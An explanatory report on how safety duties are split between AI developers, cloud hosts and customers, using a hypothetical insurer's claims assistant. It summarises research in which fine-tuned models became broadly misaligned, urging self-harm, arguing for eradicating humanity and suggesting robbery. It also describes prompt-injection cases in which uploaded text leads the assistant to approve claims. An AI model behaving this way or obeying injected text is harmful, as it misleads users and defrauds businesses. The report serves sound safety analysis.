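# Who is responsible for safety when a vendor runs an AI model and a customer supplies the data and prompts

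## Who controls what when a company rents an AI model?

AI as a service is the sale of access to an AI model that another company has built and runs. The buyer sends text, images or documents over a network and gets back the model's answers, but never the model itself. According to *AI-as-a-service* (2026), a guide from the British law firm RPC, most AI tools that businesses procure involve this arrangement to some degree, because building them from scratch is prohibitively expensive. Several companies therefore contribute to each answer, and how much each can see or alter depends on who has the model's files and who operates the machines.

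### What the customer is renting

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well, and even specialists can only partly work out what a given group of weights does. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, duplicate it or train it further, for instance to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Developers of the strongest commercial models therefore keep the file to themselves or place it only with cloud companies under contract. In its May 2026 service terms, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, also forbids customers and their users to extract weights from its AI services.

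Running a model on an input is called inference. The software splits the input into short pieces of text, converts them to numbers, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. It picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the model doesn't learn from a customer's prompt unless somebody stores the prompt and later trains the model on it. But the machine needs the prompt in readable form during inference, so its operator could in principle read the prompt too, unless the operator has designed the system to lock out its own staff.

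A customer can shape a model's behaviour in two main ways. The easier one is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer's software places ahead of every conversation, such as an order to discuss only home insurance and never promise a payment. The customer can rewrite it in a minute and the change takes effect with the next request, though the model will not always follow it. The other is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset that the customer chooses. Unlike a system prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, producing a new version whose behaviour nobody can fully predict from the training examples.

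### Four parties and an insurer

The developer is the company that trained the model and owns its weights. The cloud host is the company whose computers run the model, and it may also be the developer. The customer is the organisation that buys access and supplies prompts, documents or training data. The user is a person who uses the customer's product.

"Vendor" means whoever sells access to the model, which may not be the company that developed it or the one that runs it. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is an AWS service that offers models from many developers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models, which Anthropic developed but AWS runs. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which Alibaba developed. A business that uses both through one Bedrock account therefore has two vendors.

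A hypothetical insurer pays $240,000 a year for a cloud-hosted model. It fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old claim files, adds a system prompt and offers the result to policyholders as a claims assistant. The assistant tells them which documents to send and whether a loss looks covered. The insurer is the customer and the policyholders are the users. The arrangement the insurer chose determines what the developer and the cloud host can see of the assistant's work.

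### Where the model runs, and who runs it

In the simplest case, the insurer buys directly from the developer and uses the model through the developer's API (an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's). The developer then holds the weights, runs the model, receives the prompts and decides when to replace the model. The insurer may be able to negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and outputs after processing, but every prompt still passes through the developer's systems.

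Bedrock separates these functions. *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs the inference and keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic has no access to what customers hold on Bedrock and accepts no responsibility for the cloud platform. AWS may give a developer information about a customer's use of its model, but not the content, so Anthropic could learn that the insurer uses Claude heavily without seeing any of its claims.

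AWS sees more, though how much depends on the model. Bedrock is generally designed for "zero operator access", which keeps AWS staff away from customers' data, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out the exceptions. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, scans it automatically and may have staff review whatever the scan flags. For most OpenAI models, it stores only flagged traffic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer that refuses all storage cannot normally use the two Fable models, while AWS stores nothing for an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8 under any setting. The Fable rule comes from Anthropic, whose *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* imposed 30-day storage on every platform from June 2026. Anthropic softened the policy in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy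 for Mythos and Fable model use*. On Bedrock, AWS carries out the review that Anthropic requires, and Anthropic never receives the prompts.

Claude Platform on AWS, a product with a very similar name, reverses these positions. AWS opened it to all customers on May 11 (AWS, 2026). The customer signs in with an AWS account, manages permissions with AWS tools and pays through AWS, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's security boundary. AWS's service terms require the customer to accept processing wherever Anthropic chooses, although the customer can pay a ten per cent surcharge to keep inference in the United States.

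Anthropic and AWS describe their roles slightly differently. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* identifies Anthropic as the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf) for prompts and outputs, while AWS handles only billing and identity records. In its own guide to the product, AWS calls both companies "independent data processors". Anthropic advises organisations that need AWS as their sole processor to use Bedrock instead. An insurer could easily choose the wrong product if it went only by which company bills it.

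Physical location is an equally poor guide to who controls a model. In December 2026 Amazon announced that Claude models could run inside a customer's own data centre. The customer provides space and electricity, while AWS installs and operates the machines to security requirements that Anthropic set (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). This arrangement gives the customer assurance about where its prompts go, but not control of the model.

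Fine-tuning divides control further because it creates a new model. When the insurer uploads its 5,000 claim files to Bedrock, AWS makes a private copy of the model and trains it on them. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that AWS stores and manages the trained copy and uses the files only to train it. The service terms give the insurer exclusive use of the new model and bar the developer from accessing it. AWS may access it only to run the service or comply with the law.

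These are sensible protections for confidential claim files, but they make the assistant's safety harder to test. The developer tested the original model but cannot test the altered one. AWS holds the altered weights but has no particular reason to study how the model handles a claim for a burst pipe. The insurer can test the assistant only by asking it questions.

A customer has more control when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. An insurer could run R1 on computers rented from AWS, which notes that such a copy works independently of DeepSeek's own data collection. The insurer would control the weights and could change them. DeepSeek could not see the prompts or withdraw the copy, and if it found a dangerous flaw, it could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it. The cloud host would supply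 little more than the machines, though it could still suspend the account. Because of such differences, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has suggested that policymakers consider how a developer releases a system when they allocate responsibility for harm.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs inference | Who sees prompts, besides the customer | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off, besides the customer |
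|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud host's service (Amazon Bedrock) | Developer owns them; the copy in use sits in accounts that AWS controls | AWS | AWS's systems, and AWS staff for flagged traffic on a few models; not the developer | Developer issues new versions; AWS decides when to offer them | AWS, or the developer where it is the seller |
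| Cloud storefront (Claude Platform on AWS) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS can also withdraw the storefront |
| Fine-tuning on the cloud host's machines (Bedrock) | AWS stores the altered copy; the customer has exclusive use of it | AWS | As for Bedrock above | Customer, through its training data | AWS, or the developer where it is the seller |
| Open weights on rented computers | Customer, like anyone else who downloads them | Customer, on the cloud host's machines | Nobody in the normal course | Customer | Cloud host, by suspending the account |

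### Information on one side, means on the other

Suppose the model behind the claims assistant tends to misread accounts written in broken English, so the assistant discourages some policyholders from filing valid claims. The developer could correct this by training the model differently, but on Bedrock it receives none of the conversations, and a count of requests would not reveal the problem. AWS processes the conversations, but its automated checks look for violations of the usage rules, and bad advice about a leaking roof does not violate them.

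The insurer is best placed to notice the fault because it has the transcripts and knows its own policies, while a discouraged policyholder sees only one conversation. The insurer can reword the system prompt or add training examples, which may help, but it cannot inspect the original weights to find the cause or fix the same fault for the developer's other customers.

The central difficulty in dividing responsibility for a rented model is that the party able to prevent a harm may not be the one with the information to notice it. Some faults do not raise this problem. For example, if the 5,000 claim files predate a change in the insurer's flood cover, the assistant may give policyholders the old rules, but the insurer can both spot and correct the error. The hard cases are those in which a weakness of the general model appears only in one customer's use.

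Researchers had identified much of this by 2020, when vendors mostly offered narrow services such as face detection and translation. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) observed that vendors sold generic models "at a click" and stayed fairly "hands-off" about what customers did with them. The same object recognition service could sort stock in one customer's warehouse and support another's video surveillance. The researchers proposed that vendors watch for patterns of use that warranted a closer look, rather than "running blind". Vendors already counted requests for billing, and a very high rate of face searches, for example, might point to surveillance of a whole population. The researchers also recognized that vendors might hesitate because customers might not accept being watched and monitoring might expose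 vendors to more liability.

Large cloud hosts now do much of this monitoring, as the Bedrock rules show. It works well for detecting misuse that leaves a trace in the traffic, but it helps the policyholder with the leaking roof much less, because that conversation looks like any other.

In *Out of Context*, Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied a problem closer to that second kind of failure, bias in AI services. They sorted the services by how much control the customer keeps, from platforms on which customers build models with their own data to finished products that the vendor manages entirely. They argued that whether a model treats people fairly depends on where and on whom it is used, and that no vendor can foresee every use of a generic product. Customers, meanwhile, may find it "difficult if not impossible" to identify and mitigate problems in systems they do not control. The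 argument also applies fairly directly to safety, since an answer that is harmless in one product can be dangerous in another.

Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, argued that these vendors hold significant power because so many applications depend on their services, and examined how far EU law shields them when customers use the services illegally. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, questioned treating an AI system as the work of one organisation. They described it instead as the joint work of several companies linked by data flows. The claims assistant fits that description because its answers depend on the developer's training, the host's operation of the model and the insurer's claim files, and none of the three companies can see the whole system.

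## Which failures can each party cause or prevent?

A hosted model can develop a fault at any stage, from base training to its replacement by the vendor. Who can cause, detect or fix the fault depends on the stage.

| Stage | Who can introduce a fault | Who is best placed to detect it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | Developer | Developer for general faults; customer for faults that appear only in its product | Developer |
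| Fine-tuning | Customer, through its examples; developer, through the original model; either customer or vendor, through the training settings | Vendor for general safety; customer for its own subject | Customer, by retraining; vendor, by refusing to release the tuned model |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Connected documents and tools | Customer, or an outsider whose document the model reads | Customer, with help from the vendor's filters | Customer |
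| Inference | Cloud host | Cloud host, sometimes after a customer's complaint | Cloud host |
| Model updates | Developer or cloud host | Customer | Customer, by adapting its product; vendor, by keeping the old version available |

Only the developer can correct a fault in base training, so the insurer's main protection against such faults is to test the model on the insurer's own questions before buying it, and to choose another if the answers are poor.

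Late in training, the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. This safety training is expensive, and the vendor does not repeat it after a customer fine-tunes the model. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing ways to protect fine-tuned models, the vendor "implicitly assumes" that the model will still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. Experiments since 2023 suggest that fine-tuned models may not reliably do so.

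### Harmless data can weaken safety training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat with 330 harmful requests covering uses that the two companies prohibited. They had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary public datasets and repeated the requests.

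One pass of training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the share of answers with the worst score from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for the Llama model. Dolly, a similar dataset, had slightly smaller effects on both models. Neither dataset was designed to do harm.

The researchers suggested that new training may overwrite some of what the model learned in safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. They also mixed examples of good refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell to 21.8 per cent, but 1,000 examples did not lower it further, and the tuned model remained much less safe than the original.

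These models are now very old. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same kind of decline after training on school maths problems, sentiment labels and code, though it also used small, older models. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals, but little evidence of how large the effect would be in a model a customer might tune today.

### Narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere

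In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. The tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity.

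How often it happened depended heavily on the questions. The rate was about 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained a comparison model on secure code, and it did not show the effect, which suggests that the flaws in the code mattered, not just training on code.

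OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the finding with data much closer to an insurer's, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on the correct answers behaved normally, while those trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

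When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad health advice in the data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. With code, it appeared only once three quarters were wrong.

The insurer can take some reassurance from the fact that the bad advice in these experiments was synthetic. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Real claim files with scattered mistakes are probably less dangerous than thousands of deliberately wrong answers, although none of these experiments used claim files.

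### How well the finding has held up

Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in each of two training runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights.

Even a smaller model can become misaligned if the customer supplies bad advice as training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, which gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong career, car or education advice, up from less than 5 per cent before. The two studies used different questions and scoring, but Wang and colleagues also found that bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code, which matters for an insurer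 because its training data is mostly advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found a practical remedy, which is to save intermediate versions of the model during training and use an earlier one. This can work because the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, it avoided the problem while preserving at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. But the remedy depends on the vendor. OpenAI offered no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein could only train it more gently, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

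Repairing a model afterwards may be less dependable. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes similarly quick repairs that depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. They concluded that the whole effect was more brittle than earlier work implied.

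Domingues and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, and their results support the basic finding. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded questions on the same subject as the training data. Control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, scored close to zero. But models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways, so the insurer could not tell from a single score whether its assistant had become deceptive or merely too agreeable.

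### Why the harm has more than one cause

The customer's data is a cause of emergent misalignment, since correct answers to the same questions did not produce it in control experiments. The developer's model is also a cause, since the same insecure code changed some models and not others.

Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation that connects the two. During base training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a character who gives bad advice and behaves badly in other ways. The researchers looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the tuned models.

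In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of similar patterns in open-weight models. They searched a million web documents from an open training collection, and the closest matches included stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model learns this kind of character from the developer's data, and the customer's data brings it out. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still contested, because other researchers emphasise the intent that the examples imply or the training process itself.

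Customer and vendor share control of the training settings, which can also cause safety failures. Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage to safety. Google lets customers adjust the step size but recommends its default, which it chose for output quality, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. A customer that accepts the default may assume that Google also chose it for safety.

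Qi and colleagues asked who would be liable if a customer accidentally removed a developer's safety measures. They thought that fine-tuning might break the causal link to the developer, and that a company tuning a model for schoolchildren should invest as much in safety as the developer did. A customer who cannot examine the weights would find that hard to do. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while ordinary tests of the model's answers found nothing wrong. Only a party with access to the model's internal activity could have seen that warning.

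It seems more reasonable to divide the work by what each party can see. The customer should check its examples and test the tuned model on its own subject. The vendor should repeat its general safety tests after tuning, because it already has the tests and access to the altered weights. The amount of training is a poor guide to whether retesting is necessary. Fine-tuning on 5,000 claim files would fall far below the EU's computing threshold for treating a customer as a model's provider, but Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment with only 6,000 examples.

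### What vendors check

Vendors can catch a problem with a tuned model at three main points. They can screen the training files, test the finished model before releasing it to the customer, and filter prompts and answers once it is in use.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the first two for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft scans the customer's files for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers exceeds a set limit. The customer cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft tells the customer which categories failed, but records only whether the model is deployable. Storing only that result protects confidential files, but an insurer could not tell from the record how narrowly its assistant had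 passed.

Screening works best on openly harmful material. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that examples that weaken a model's safety are harder to catch when they look harmless. Testing the finished model is therefore more important, since it measures the effect of the data and doesn't depend on recognising bad examples. But Microsoft's four categories do not include wrong advice about flood cover. Microsoft (2025) separately advises customers to repeat their own evaluations, including attempts to provoke unsafe answers, after one type of fine-tuning.

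Other vendors leave more to the customer. Google can run an evaluation automatically after tuning, but the customer has to request it and choose what to measure. The example in Google's instructions measures fluency. Anthropic's terms include a clause on fine-tuning that covers the customer's data and permission to train but does not assign anyone to test the result.

### Which models can customers still fine-tune?

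The choice is narrowing, at least for the strongest commercial models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to let existing customers keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027, but it listed no newer OpenAI model among its tuned models. Google's July 2026 instructions use the more recent Gemini 3.5 Flash.

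AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* (July 2026 version) lists several Amazon Nova and Meta Llama models but only one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. AWS also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a rule for scoring answers instead of a set of good answers. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models for this. The scoring rule can itself cause failures. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a model for wrong answers also caused misalignment, and an insurer that rewarded quick closure of claims might unintentionally reward the model for discouraging claims.

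An insurer that wants a tuned assistant on Bedrock will therefore probably need a model other than a recent Claude. It could choose Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta developed and AWS hosts. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with insecure code, that model became misaligned in one training run but not clearly in the other. The insurer should test every tuned version it intends to use, even if an earlier version trained on the same files showed no problems.

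### Prompts, documents, tools and inference

Responsibility is clearer for the system prompt, because the insurer writes it and can test and correct it. If the prompt tells the assistant to reassure policyholders and the assistant starts promising payments, the insurer should check the prompt first. The developer shares responsibility only to the extent that the model fails to follow a clear instruction.

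Connected documents and tools are also mainly the customer's concern. Typically, the insurer's software searches its policy documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Tools let the model operate other software, for example to look up a claim or change its status. The insurer decides which documents the model reads and what the tools may do, so it can remove an outdated policy or withdraw a permission the assistant doesn't need.

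Outsiders can also introduce faults. For example, a claimant may upload a document containing text that the model mistakes for an instruction. The developer can train the model to resist this, and the vendor can look for suspicious text. ESG's *AI Content Safety Controls for Azure AI Foundry* describes a control of this kind that Microsoft announced in 2025. Neither the developer nor the vendor can guarantee success, so the insurer's limits on what the tools can do matter more.

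The cloud host can also cause failures during inference. A software error might cut off the end of a long document, or a cheaper method of running the model might make it slightly less accurate. The insurer would notice only that the answers had gotten worse. The cloud host has the technical records and is the only party that can repair the service.

The vendor may also filter live traffic. Microsoft sorts prompts and answers by severity in the same four categories it uses for tuned models, and does not store the text for this purpose. Such a filter checks each exchange separately, unlike monitoring that looks for patterns across many requests. It can miss harmful text or block harmless text, such as a policyholder's description of injuries from an assault. Microsoft applies filters by default but lets customers configure them for each deployment, so if a harmful answer gets through, the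 cause may be the filter or the customer's settings.

### When the vendor changes the model

A safety test applies to one version of a model. If the insurer spends two months checking its assistant's answers and the vendor then withdraws the underlying model, the insurer must repeat much of that work.

Customers can reduce the risk of a sudden change by choosing a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A name ending in "latest" may point to a different model from one month to the next. Vendors eventually retire dated versions, though, and Microsoft warns that every request to a retired model fails.

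OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says this gives customers time to evaluate replacements and test their applications. On 14 October 2026, however, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027, three months later. Customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. OpenAI accepts no new training jobs after 6 January, so a customer who wanted to fine-tune a replacement there would have to start by then. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, to close on 30 November, midway through the notice period.

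The choice of cloud host can considerably affect how long a customer has to test a successor to a tuned model. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft planned to keep tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until 14 October 2027, nine months longer than OpenAI. Anthropic warns customers in its terms that changes to a cloud platform "may materially impact" their use of its models.

Sometimes a customer has no obvious successor model to test. One customer described running a live service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's developer forum. Google had scheduled that model's shutdown for June 2026 but did not yet offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. Google later added fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the customer would still have had to train and test a new version.

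Even a customer that can repeat its training on a newer model should not expect the same behaviour, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that identical data affected different models very differently. Microsoft emphasises in its migration guidance that a new model can silently change the format of its answers or the way it uses tools, according to The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026). Tests outside the live service can miss such changes, so Microsoft recommends trying the new model on a small part of the live traffic first.

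Vendors have good reasons to retire old models, which are expensive to maintain and may have flaws that newer ones lack. A dangerous flaw may justify very short notice. But the vendor chooses the date, while the customer pays to test the replacement and has to answer to its users if those tests are incomplete.

### Three failures at the insurer

Suppose a policyholder asks the insurer's assistant to help describe an old carpet stain as storm damage, and it writes a convincing false claim. The original Llama model would have refused. Nothing in the 5,000 files encourages fraud, but Qi and colleagues found that fraud and deception were among the areas where training on harmless data weakened safety most consistently. Meta could not have caught the problem, because it never saw the retrained model. AWS could have caught it by repeating a general safety test after training, and the insurer could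 have caught it by including dishonest requests in its own tests. The insurer had the stronger reason to test for this, because some of its users stand to gain from fraud.

In another case, a contractor's repair estimate contains text that the assistant treats as an instruction to approve the claim. The insurer has allowed the assistant to change a claim's status, so the approval goes through. Better training by Meta or a filter from AWS might have prevented this, but the insurer could have stopped it reliably by requiring an employee to approve every payment.

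The last failure begins when AWS retires the model. The insurer trains a newer Llama on the same files and checks that its advice is accurate. But the new model writes a policyholder's excess as "1,500" where the old one wrote "1500", and the insurer's software reads only the digit before the comma. The insurer then wrongly tells policyholders that they must pay the first $1 of a loss instead of the first $1,500. The insurer could have found the error by testing the whole product instead of the model alone. Meta and AWS could not have known how the insurer's software reads numbers, but AWS's retirement date limited how long the insurer had to test.

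## How do industry frameworks divide the safety work?

Cloud companies had to divide responsibility with their customers long before they rented out AI models. They usually follow the shared responsibility model, in which the cloud host secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. If the insurer keeps its claim files on rented disks, the host guards the building and repairs the machines, and is at fault if a disk is stolen. The insurer decides which employees can open the files, and is at fault if it leaves one open to the public.

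The division depends on the type of service. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* explains that a company with its own data centre is responsible for everything, and that moving to the cloud transfers some duties to the host. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and manages the software on them. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the host also manages the software that the customer builds its product on. Under software as a service (SaaS), the customer rents a finished product and is responsible for little more than its data and how its employees use the product.

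### Why the cloud model fits AI poorly

This division works well for storage because a disk returns exactly what the customer put on it, but a language model produces new text. The claims assistant could invent an exclusion for burst pipes even if AWS's machines worked perfectly and the insurer's documents were accurate. The model's behaviour is neither infrastructure nor something the customer put there, and much of it comes from a third company's training. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* makes a similar point about security: the cloud host did not necessarily build the model, so responsibility for the model's integrity depends on how the customer obtained it.

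Some writers think the cloud model needs little change. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) argues that the cloud industry "already solved this problem conceptually" and that the same structure applies to AI. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* compares the customer to a driver, who is responsible for speeding even though somebody else built the car. The comparison is fair for deliberate misuse, but it is less helpful for an insurer that has fine-tuned its model with the vendor's tools, because the insurer has changed how the model itself behaves.

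### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

The most detailed attempt to adapt the cloud model is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI's governing board approved it on 26 May. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024), by two Google security executives, presents the group as a forum for work on AI security.

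The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) divides an AI system into five layers and describes the customer's role in each layer for four types of service. It classifies Amazon Bedrock as platform as a service (PaaS).

| Layer | What it covers | SaaS | PaaS | Agent platform | IaaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, legal compliance, staff training | Shared | Customer | Customer | Customer |
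| Information | Data and who or what may use it | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| Application | The product built around the model, with its guardrails | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| Platform | The machines and services that run the model | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | None | Evaluating the model | Shared | Customer |

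CoSAI's central rule is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party", as distinct from the responsible party. In the usual management convention, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. For example, CoSAI makes an application's developer accountable for its safety systems and the organisation using the application responsible for them.

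The rule is hard to reconcile with the table, where 11 of the 20 entries are "Shared". CoSAI says "Shared" means each side has "defined, complementary obligations", so the rule can work only after someone has split each layer into smaller tasks. Chuvala (2026), a security consultant, gives an example in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*. If a company hosts its software with another provider and calls Claude through Anthropic's API, that provider is responsible for keeping the software online and Anthropic is responsible for keeping the model available. Chuvala warns against treating these as one activity.

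CoSAI also limits its scope to security. It lists safety, bias and hallucinations (false answers stated as fact) as important but outside the project, although its framework makes the developer accountable for "model safety and security systems". The framework therefore gives an insurer less help with preventing wrong advice on flood cover than with stopping hackers.

### A chatbot leaks personal data

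CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection attack, in which an outsider uses text to trick a model into following their instructions. The attack gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. In the insurer's case, the chatbot would be the claims assistant, running on a Llama model through Bedrock.

At the model layer, Meta is accountable for how vulnerable the original model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. At the platform layer, AWS is accountable for protections such as keeping each customer's processes separate, which stops the attack from spreading to other companies. At the application layer, the chatbot's developer is accountable for checking inputs and restricting access to data, which should have kept the chatbot away from the personal records. The organisation that deployed the chatbot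 is accountable for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot may use and having a plan for incidents.

CoSAI (2026), the group's announcement of the framework, presents this division as a way to ask which controls failed and who must fix them, instead of who is at fault. This helps the insurer's engineers, who could start restricting the database without waiting for Meta to admit a fault. But the insurer both built and deployed the assistant, so it is two of the four accountable parties.

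The division is also incomplete. Meta can document a weakness, but no model resists every injection, and CoSAI does not specify how much resistance is enough. On a PaaS service, CoSAI marks accountability for the documents an assistant retrieves as "Shared", so if the malicious text arrived in one of them, the attack would have entered through the only part of the system without a single owner. CoSAI supplies a prompt that an organisation can give to a language model, along with the framework, to work out who should lead the detection, containment and repair.

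### What changes when the assistant can act

CoSAI rates the autonomy of AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, on a scale from 0 to 5 adapted from the one for self-driving cars. At levels 0 and 1, the system only provides information or takes single steps that a person initiates, and the user or organisation is accountable for its actions. At levels 2 and 3, a person approves the agent's plans or supervises its work, and the application's developer is accountable and must build the approval steps and guardrails. At levels 4 and 5, people handle only exceptions or review the work afterwards, and the supplier of the agent platform "assumes shared accountability" with the application's developer.

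An insurer's assistant that tells policyholders which documents to send is at level 0. One that drafts payments for an employee to approve is at level 2, and one that pays small claims itself and refers only unusual ones to staff is at level 4. Because the insurer built the application, moving from level 0 to level 2 only shifts accountability between its departments. An outside company becomes accountable for the agent's behaviour only at level 4, where CoSAI no longer assigns accountability to a single owner and mistakes become harder for a person to catch.

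CoSAI partly compensates by asking for more testing. It recommends that organisations with agents at levels 4 and 5 test their off switches every month or after each deployment. Its sample plan for a safety violation requires a halt within ten seconds. It also recommends that organisations using level 5 agents get contract clauses covering the agents' decisions. According to Chuvala, Anthropic's contract with customers does not set limits on autonomy, so customers have to set their own.

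### Microsoft's layers and the Cloud Security Alliance's controls

Microsoft divides the work into three layers, the AI platform, the application and its usage, and generally makes whoever performs a task responsible for its security. Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust* lists model safety, tuning and the governance of training data under the platform, so CoSAI's claim that three-layer models do not address training data seems unfair to Microsoft.

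The larger difference is that Microsoft divides the work between only two parties, itself and the customer. A customer using an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud therefore has one company to call, but cannot tell from this division whether Microsoft or OpenAI would correct a fault in the model. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, which leave the customer with the least to secure. This is sensible advice for a company with little expertise, though Microsoft also has a commercial interest in giving it.

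The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, lists safeguards and sets out what each type of company should do about each one. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives and a 320-question questionnaire, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The matrix distinguishes model providers, cloud hosts, companies that run AI platforms, companies that build applications, and customers.

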